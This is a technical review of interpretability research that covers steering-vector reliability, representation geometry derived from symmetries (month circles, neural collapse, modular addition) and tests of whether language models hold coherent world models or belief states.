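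The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. For capitals, steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the logit lens succeeded only if it gave the answer's token as the next one. Even with steering, the logit lens succeeded at most 7.8% of the time, possibly because the answer often came a few tokens later.

### One vector, different inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the effect of one vector varies between inputs. They used 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Each question had two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which matched the target behaviour. They measured the log-odds of the matching answer over the other at seven steering strengths, then took the slope of the log-odds against strength. In several datasets, the slope was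 negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that the vector shifted the model towards the other answer.

A constant J predicts this, though it looks like a failure of linearity. If J is constant, the added vector would change the log-odds of "A" over "B" by the same amount k for every question. The slope would be k where A is the matching answer and −k where B is. Tan and colleagues had made each letter the matching answer equally often, so steering would go the wrong way for half the inputs and have no effect on average.

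The datasets where steering worked for both letters are therefore the ones that contradict a constant J. To favour the right letter each time, later layers have to combine the added vector with information about which letter stands for which answer. The results show signs of both patterns. Some models were easier to steer towards A in one dataset and towards B in another, and in some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters.

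Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the same Llama model's activations on 36 such datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and the concept vector separated the two kinds of activation well. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation.

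The same correlations could arise if a dataset mixed several linearly encoded behaviours, because their differences would also point in different directions. The failure may therefore occur because the behaviour isn't encoded linearly or because the vector is poorly estimated. Braun also found that different prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is compatible with linear features, because M_ij depends only on the component of v_i along Jᵀw_j.

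### Larger doses and combinations

Probabilities are the wrong scale for testing proportionality. Suppose three tokens have scores of −6, −2 and 0, and each unit of a steering vector adds 2, 1 and 0 to these scores. The probability of the middle token is 12% without steering, 58% after three units and 12% again after six, although every score changes linearly. Its log-odds against the third token rise by 1 with each unit.

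Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most token probabilities rise and then fall like this in a simplified model with linear scores, and observed the pattern in real language models. The dose at the peak depends on the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a judge's ratings of a trait also rose and then fell as the dose increased, while coherence declined steadily. Such a curve does not show whether the non-linearity comes from J, from the conversion of scores to probabilities, or from the judge's reaction to incoherent text. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also rejects a response proportional to the dose, for both chat models and agents, and notes that a ratio of two slopes therefore depends on the dose.

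Additivity is easy to misjudge too, because vectors can work less well together than alone even if their effects add exactly. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the steering vectors for a concise and an expert tone in one model. If each vector raised its own tone by 1 and lowered the other by 0.45, adding both would raise each tone by only 0.55.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that traits were expressed less as more vectors were combined, and that with four traits most methods produced no expression or the opposite. This could happen even in a perfectly additive network if the vector for one trait reduces the expression of another. To test additivity, an experimenter has to compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects on the same reading.

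### Activation plateaus

Very weak steering may do almost nothing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and measured how far the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect and larger ones had a strong effect. Researchers call the range with little effect an activation plateau. If J were constant, the movement would grow in proportion to the change in activations from the start, so a plateau rules out a linear downstream response over that range. It also means that an M_ij calculated from a tiny push can be close to zero for a vector that steers well at ordinary strength.

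Linear features might even explain the plateau. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress these small disturbances without suppressing the features themselves. It should then be more sensitive to a push along one feature than to an equally large push split between two.

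Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with pairs of concept vectors, such as those for wealth and gender. Let x and y be the amounts of the two vectors in a mixture just large enough to leave the plateau, each divided by the amount needed when that vector acts alone. If the network responds only to the overall size of a push in these units, x² + y² = 1. They fitted an exponent p to xᵖ + yᵖ = 1 and found a median of 2.30 for 318 pairs of concept vectors, compared with 2.02 for vectors made from randomly paired texts. The effect is small, since an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger at p = 2.3 than at p = 2, but p also averaged above 2 in five other models.

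Partial cancellation between the two vectors' downstream effects could also produce this result. If a network responds to the squared length of the downstream change, a single pair would give p ≈ 2.3 at an equal mixture when the cosine between the two effects is about −0.09. Most pairs would have to cancel slightly in this way to explain the median. Repeating each test with one vector reversed would check for this, because effects that had partly cancelled would then reinforce each other and p would fall below 2.

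Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider explanations that do not involve correcting errors in individual features, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards ordinary ones. A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions that maximised p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

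## Shapes predicted from symmetries of the data or task

Many language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Researchers discovered this by examining activations, but the circle also follows from a symmetry of the training text. How often two months appear together depends on the interval between them, not on where in the year they fall.

### How intervals produce a circle

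Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings. They compare the probability P_ij that the words i and j occur near each other with P_iP_j, the value it would have if the words were unrelated:

> M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

Common embedding methods approximately learn this table. With enough dimensions, and if M has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j equals M_ij.

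Suppose that M_ij for two months depends only on the interval d between them, counted the short way round the year, and call this value m(d). January and March then have the same value as June and August, so each row of the 12 by 12 table is the row above it shifted one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. For any whole number k,

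> Σ_j m(i − j) cos(30°kj) = λ_k cos(30°ki), where λ_k = Σ_d m(d) cos(30°kd).

The same holds for the sine, with the same λ_k. The eigenvectors of the dot products give the principal components of the word vectors, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the yearly wave (k = 1) has the largest eigenvalue, month j has coordinates √(λ₁/6)·(cos 30°j, sin 30°j) on the first two components, so the months lie on a circle with neighbours 30° apart.

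The symmetry does not determine which wave comes first. If months half a year apart occurred together most often, a wave with even k would come first, and January and July would have the same position. In practice, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between months, so the yearly wave comes first.

A year with four seasons is small enough to work out in full. Let M be 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The eigenvalues are 5 for the constant pattern, 3 for the yearly sine and cosine, and 1 for the pattern that alternates from season to season. Subtracting the mean vector removes the constant pattern and leaves these coordinates:

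| Season | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Summer | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two components form a circle, and the third bends it up and down into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle in the vectors for the months.

### Months, years and wars

They trained embeddings for 25,000 words on English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of two months did depend almost entirely on the interval between them, and the months' vectors formed the expected circle. The activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January" also formed a circle, although the derivation covers only word embeddings.

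Principal components are computed without using the order of the months. If all orders round a circle were equally likely, the months would fall in calendar order about once in 20 million times. But any representation in which neighbouring months are most similar would probably produce that order too. A stricter test is whether the dot product between each pair of months stays the same when both months move forward by one. Karkada and colleagues show the predicted and measured tables side by side but don't state a tolerance. The two tables look alike.

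They did fit one parameter, the rate at which co-occurrence falls with the interval, but they fitted it to the word counts and not to the vectors, so it could not be tuned to reduce the residual. They left "May" out when computing the components of the word embeddings, because "may" is also a verb. Results from Gemma support this choice. When the prompt was only the name of the month, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer, but after "The month of the year is" the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory predicts the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves well, but it usually gets their absolute size wrong because the real M has many negative eigenvalues.

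Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The measured curve has this shape, except for kinks at the two world wars. The symmetry assumption fails there because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

### Deleting the evidence for the circle

Embeddings might form a circle simply because they reproduce the counts for pairs of months. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the table to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would reproduce these zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely approximated the deleted values.

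The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps the strongest patterns in the table, and removing 144 entries hardly changes a pattern shared by many seasonal words. With a small table of only the months and ten seasonal words, the months were again in the right order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order.

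This is evidence against direct copying and for a shared cause, the time of year, which affects many words at once. The experiment used only word embeddings, so it does not show whether a language model trained on altered text would keep its circle.

### Neural collapse

The symmetry can also come from the task. Suppose a network learns to sort images into C classes of equal size. The training objective treats all classes alike, so the most symmetrical solution gives every class mean the same length L and every pair of class means the same cosine ρ. If we measure the means m₁, …, m_C from their common average, they add up to zero. The earlier calculation for three such vectors then generalises to

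> 0 = |m₁ + … + m_C|² = CL² + C(C − 1)L²ρ,

and ρ = −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the angle is about 96°.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that keep training after they stop making errors on the training images. They found that the final activations for each class shrink towards the class mean and the class means form a symmetrical arrangement, a process they named neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that researchers have since observed this arrangement across many datasets and architectures. It develops gradually, starting before the training errors disappear.

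The predicted cosine of −1/(C − 1) is easier to match by chance than it looks. The pairwise cosines of any centred vectors of equal length have this average, and independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy the full prediction because they are almost perpendicular and about equally long before centring. The test can still distinguish the prediction from a rival hypothesis that similar classes stay close together, with cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. Random vectors would also not reproduce two other parts of neural collapse, the vanishing spread within each class and the alignment of the output weights with the class means.

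A symmetrical objective does not guarantee a symmetrical solution. For example, pictures of cats resemble pictures of dogs, and the network needs enough parameters to reach a symmetrical solution despite this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that collapse also depends on the loss function and the course of optimisation.

The clearest failure is on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard image classifier did not collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or on a new task, although the original experiments had linked the late phase of training to better generalisation. The symmetry argument gives no reason to expect collapse on test images, because they are not part of the training objective. The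 argument also does not apply directly to next-token prediction, where the classes are tokens with very unequal frequencies.

### Two algorithms for addition on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used symmetries to distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers. They trained small networks to add modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles, with the number a at (cos wa, sin wa) for some multiple w of 2π/59.

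The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points and works out the answer from its direction. They give these scores to a candidate answer c:

> Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
>
> Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish the two sums. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w.

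Gradient symmetricity measures whether the two inputs affect a score in the same way. For each triple (a, b, c), the experimenter computes the gradients of the score for c with respect to the vector for a and the vector for b. The statistic is the average cosine between these two gradients. The Pizza score depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients are identical and the statistic is 1. For the Clock formula, the gradients point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs. The identity a + b = b + a does not determine the statistic, because it only relates the gradients at (a, b) to those at (b, a).

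Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b:

> q = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

The Pizza formula gives the correct answer the same score for all pairs with the same difference a − b, so q = 0. The Clock formula gives every correct answer the same score, so q is 0/0, which is undefined. In a real network some variation always remains, and if it is unrelated to a − b, q is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues regard values from 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and values from 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clock.

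They compared a network with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives both inputs fixed, equal weight:

| Statistic | Pizza formula | Clock formula | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | near 1, given unrelated variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The Pizza formula fits the network with constant attention well. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in all its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network's symmetric gradients are weaker evidence for Pizza, because its equal attention weights already make such gradients likely.

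The network with ordinary attention is a worse match for Clock. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples, which gives a sampling error of about 0.07, so a value of 0.33 would be unlikely if the true value were 0. They predicted only that the gradients would be asymmetric, and the network met that looser standard.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the network identified as a Clock does not use the Clock algorithm. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency. In both networks released by Zhong and colleagues, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group's inputs, and the inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both types of network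 use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then computed the two statistics for many more networks, using every possible triple. The values for constant and ordinary attention differed on average, but neither statistic always separated them. Networks that received the two number vectors side by side had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which were supposed to indicate Clock. But their first layer formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps a and b separate, instead of the circle of sums that defines a Clock. The values predicted for Clock also fit other algorithms that nobody had considered in 2023, so the statistics are better at ruling out an algorithm than at identifying one.

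### Different changes that produce the same interval

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a symmetry in how language models represent relations. In one of their prompts, a conference takes place between January 13 and March 13, which is "the same time as between May 13 and", so the next word should be "July". The first two months affect the answer only through the interval between them. Moving the second date a month later or the first date a month earlier lengthens the interval by one month, so both changes should have the same effect on any representation of it.

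They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months through Llama-3.1-8B. To isolate the part of the activation that depends jointly on the first two months, they averaged over the third month, then subtracted the overall mean and the separate effect of each of the first two. If what remains depends only on the interval between those two months, all pairs with the same interval have the same vector.

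The test quantity, called the mode fraction, is the share of the vectors' total squared length that remains after replacing each vector with the average for its interval. It equals 1 when the vectors depend only on the interval. For random vectors, its expected value is 11/121, or 0.09, because the joint part can vary in 11 × 11 = 121 independent patterns, and 11 of these depend only on the interval. A similar test checks whether the part that depends jointly on all three months depends only on the correct answer. Its chance value is 11/1,331, or 0.008.

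The vectors for the first two months were strongly organised by interval in the middle layers. The three-month vectors abruptly became organised by the answer around layers 17 and 18 of 32. Six other models showed the same sequence, though the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

However, the model also organised the other two pairs of months by interval, although those intervals are irrelevant to the answer. Removing the joint vectors for these pairs barely changed the model's accuracy, whereas removing the ones for the first two months around layers 15 to 17 reduced it sharply. When the prompt listed three talks and asked for the date of the second, the model still organised the pairs by interval, although this part of the activation was small. Like Karkada and colleagues, Arora and colleagues conclude that this kind of geometry can arise just because months occur together.

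A correctly predicted shape is therefore evidence about how the data influence the representation, but the network may not use that shape. Word embeddings, for example, contain the circle of months but have no later layers that could use it. To test whether a model uses such a shape, Arora and colleagues steered the model with the difference between the average vectors for two intervals, and its answer tended to move by the corresponding number of months. Vectors from prompts about hours had a similar effect on prompts about months.

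These experiments do not quite test the original prediction about effects. In one version, Arora and colleagues replaced the joint vector with the average of two others, one from moving the second month forward and one from moving the first month back. Steering with each of these two vectors separately and comparing the results would show whether the two changes have the same effect on the rest of the network.

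### Different shapes for the same function

Networks that compute the same function can also have representations with very different shapes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied changes to the parameters of a one-hidden-layer network that leave its output the same for every input. They proved that a broad class of these changes affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

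Rescaling is the simplest symmetry. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so tripling the neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the network's output unchanged. But the angles between activations can change, as they did for the keys of an attention head.

Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. They also found networks that have highly correlated tables but compute different functions. For ReLU networks, the range of possible similarity between a network's table and any given reference table grows with the number of neurons, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. When there are few test inputs relative to their dimension, that range generally runs from almost perfect agreement to almost perfect disagreement.

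A preference for small weights can remove this freedom. Under certain conditions, all the networks that compute a given function with the smallest total squared weights have the same table of similarities, whatever their width. Unnecessary features disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training methods penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards this minimum, but they may not reach it.

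The 30° spacing of the months depends on a similar assumption. Word2vec, a standard embedding method, learns two vectors for each word, and its objective constrains only the dot products between the two sets. Multiplying one set by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other to compensate leaves these products unchanged but could stretch the circle into an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two sets start out balanced, in which case training keeps them balanced. Measuring the spacing therefore tests this assumption together with the symmetry of the text. The order of the months round the loop is a more robust prediction, because such stretching does not change it.

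## Do different routes to the same situation give the same predictions?

Two games can reach the same board position by different moves. Let q(s) be the board position, or more generally the situation, that a history s leads to. If the unified world model hypothesis is true, the model's probabilities for the next token depend only on q(s), so they are equal after any two histories with q(s₁) = q(s₂). Adding the same moves to both histories again leads to the same situation, so the predictions stay equal however long the game continues.

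A model that made the same predictions after every history would satisfy this equality, so a full test also checks that the model distinguishes histories that lead to different situations.

### Defining states by what can follow

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. For example, a walker on a line with positions 1, 2 and 3 starts at 1 and moves one place left (L) or right (R) at a time. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 3. The histories R and RRL both end at position 2, so the same moves can follow them. The history RR ends at position 3, where R is illegal, so the continuation R distinguishes it from the other two.

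The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that we can recover the states from the legal sequences alone. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is legal after both or after neither. If there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, the smallest automaton for these sequences has one state per class. The walker's legal histories fall into three classes, one for each position. An experimenter can therefore test for states using only a model's outputs, so changing coordinates inside the network can't affect the result.

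With three positions, the legal next moves identify the state. With five, both moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so only longer continuations can distinguish these positions. For example, LL is legal from position 3 but not from position 2.

A model can therefore fail even if almost all its moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

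### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states consists of the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. In the example with five positions, LL belongs to the boundary between positions 3 and 2. A model's boundary between two histories consists of the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first history but not after the second. Language models give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01.

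Their compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the true boundary between them is empty. They sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first history and check whether it accepts them after the second. A single rejection gives the pair a score of 0.

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is legal from the first state only. The model that gives every column equal probability passes every compression test but has a recall of 0.

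Comparing which continuations the model accepts, rather than their exact probabilities, relies less on the assumption that a history contains no relevant information beyond the current state. For example, the opening moves of a game may reveal how strong the players are, and their strength affects which legal move is likely to come next. Even when only accepted continuations are compared, this could push a legal move below the threshold after one history but not the other.

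### Taxi routes and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

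| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. Neither result showed how badly the first two models would do on compression and distinction.

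The championship model's compression score could partly reflect the players' strength and style, but its response to detours suggests a more basic problem. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with other legal moves, only 5% of its games stayed entirely legal, compared with 97% for the model trained on synthetic games. Similarly, random detours at 10% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 8% for the taxi model trained on shortest routes. The taxi model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with detours at half the turns.

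The random-walk model's scores depend heavily on the threshold, ε. Its compression score was 0.16 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at 0.01 (in a smaller sample than the table's) and 0.79 at 0.0001. At 0.0001 it still distinguished different states almost perfectly, but at 0.000001 compression rose to 0.99 and distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the taxi models coherent. That is true if coherence requires near-perfect scores, but a reader who saw only the result for 0.0001 would think much better of the random-walk model.

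### The same facts in different words

Seating puzzles extend the test to ordinary language. Three people sit in three seats, and a state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. Different statements can allow the same arrangements and so describe the same state. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, pairs of descriptions of the same state and asked whether each of five further statements was possible. Depending on the model, all five answers matched across the two descriptions for 8% to 53% of states. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its answers matched for only 21% of states.

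This does not show that GPT-4 kept separate descriptions for different wordings. If it judged 84% of the statements correctly and its errors were independent, its two answers about a statement would agree 73% of the time, and all five pairs would agree 21% of the time. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary reasoning errors, an experimenter would need to know how often two random runs on the same wording disagree.

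### What a network carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which situations a network treats as alike when it learns something new. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled sequences, and examined its predictions for other sequences. A network that organises sequences by state should give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same state, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different states.

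This test involves fitting, because the extra training adjusts the network and rewards it for making equal predictions on training sequences with the same state. This fitting favours the hypothesis, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting states, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. For distinguishing states, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore did not give the transformer a tendency to generalise by board position.

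The networks were especially likely to confuse states with the same legal next moves, such as positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but got the set of legal moves right.

They also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But after further training to predict gravitational force, its outputs implied a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. A reference model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time. The transformer may have lacked a unified description of the orbits, or the extra training may have failed to use one, as in the Atlantis experiment.

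Vafa and colleagues cite a related failure in chemistry. In a 2025 study by Yan and others, language models made inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when its notation changed.

### A faithful map behind the illegal turns

In the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned the map of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map.

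They averaged the activations at layer 18 for each intersection and subtracted the overall average. On new rides, the nearest of these averages identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time. To check that the model uses this information, they took a taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the vector for its current intersection at layer 11, and added the vector for another intersection one move from the same destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. With vectors for random intersections, it did so in 8%. They had chosen the layer and strength of the edit based on how well it worked in these 200 cases, but when they extended the test to all 24,877 suitable cases, the edit still worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

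Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. At the end of both routes, the activations identified the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures occurred later, during the sampled continuations. When they changed only the destination, the compression score fell from 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

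The cause seems to be interference. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so interference explains part of the failure, but perhaps not all.

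Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. This resembles the confusion between Othello boards, but here it limits prediction errors, because a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

In the two models trained on shortest routes, the averages identified the position reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. The compression and distinction tests therefore gave the right result for these two models, which had also done well on the trained probe. The random-walk model's compression failure is evidence against it having both a shared map and reliable tracking over a long ride, but not against the map alone.

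### Swapping activations

Two activations that identify the same intersection might still differ in ways that affect later layers. An experimenter can check this by swapping them. If a hypothesis treats the two inputs as equivalent, it predicts that the swap will leave the output unchanged. In the taxi model, the experimenter would have to swap the activations at several earlier moves as well as the last one, because the model also uses those to determine its position.

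Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into a general test. In its main example, a network takes three numbers and outputs "yes" if the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results, while the third number and component C are irrelevant.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A should carry the same information for both. Replacing A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second should therefore leave the answer at "yes". Under the hypothesis, B's activation can't be swapped this way, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

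Such swaps can show that a hypothesis is wrong even when the network answers correctly. Suppose A and B actually pass on the numbers themselves, and the network answers "yes" when their sum is greater than 5. It answers correctly for both (5, 1, 7) and (4, 6, 2). Under the hypothesis, A's activation is interchangeable between these inputs. But moving it from the second input to the first gives 4 + 1 = 5, so the answer changes to "no".

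Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many permitted swaps as possible at once, choosing the replacement inputs at random. Redwood Research measured how much of the network's performance remained, on a scale where the original network scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels score 0%. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, the most detailed hypothesis preserved 72%. A first hypothesis about how another network continues repeated sequences preserved 35%, and a revised one preserved 86%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the revisions let information flow along more paths, which ruled out some of the swaps.

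Nobody had fixed a tolerance in advance. One of the method's authors later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A high score can also be misleading, because random swaps sometimes remove interference that had been harming the network's performance. The method requires exact equality between the hypothesised values, so it cannot directly test a component that encodes a continuous quantity.

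The swaps between sentences about Juana and Kristi were interchange interventions, a related method. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory of this method. It includes both swaps that should change the output, which correspond to the distinction test, and swaps that should make no difference, which correspond to the compression test.

In causal scrubbing, the experimenter chooses in advance which components to swap. A hypothesis can therefore fail because it names the wrong component, even if the network uses the proposed algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of early interchange interventions. Learning an alignment map avoids this problem, but an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

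### Belief states and numbers of dimensions

In the taxi and Othello tests, the history determines the state exactly. Often it only makes some states more likely than others, and the best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each state. This list of probabilities, η, is called a belief state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

> η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)),

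where the entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that the process, starting in state i, produces x and moves to state j.

A simple process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. Suppose an observer starts without knowing the position in the pattern. After "01" the next token must be R, and after "10" it is equally likely to be the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next token is therefore 0 with probability ½ in both cases. As with the positions on the line, the belief states differ in their predictions for a longer continuation. The token after that is certain to be 0 if the observer has seen "01", but has only a ¼ chance of being 0 if the observer has seen "10".

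Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated the belief states for a process with three hidden states. Plotted in a triangle, these belief states form a fractal. Linear regression from a trained transformer's activations to the belief states reproduced the fractal, including on inputs left out of the fit. When the belief states were shuffled, the regression's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

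The theory predicted the shape in advance, but finding it required a fitted map. For this process, the belief state is also a linear function of the next-token probabilities, which any good predictor has to compute. A second process is a better test because different belief states can share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the fitted representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

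The same approach works on ordinary language models that read long sequences from unfamiliar processes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 processes and obtained peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out tokens. As in the taxi model, the activations contained more information than the outputs used. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model the paper describes in most detail, were typically only about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses the last three to five tokens.

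A prediction about the number of dimensions does not require a fitted map. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs they combined into a single token. Each process has a three-number belief state that varies in two dimensions, because its entries add up to 1. Tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. They then counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. On that measure, separate tracking would need 10 components and joint tracking 135, and the trained network needed 11.

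This rules out joint tracking, but the output layer makes a low number of dimensions easier to reach. For independent processes, the logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its five parts. Three of the processes have three possible outputs and two have four, so the scores the output layer must produce vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. A network could carry additional dimensions that do not affect the next token, but this one mostly did not.

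Results with noise are more informative about whether networks are biased toward keeping the processes separate. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking the processes separately lost useful information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, but with heavier noise the activations later spread into more dimensions.

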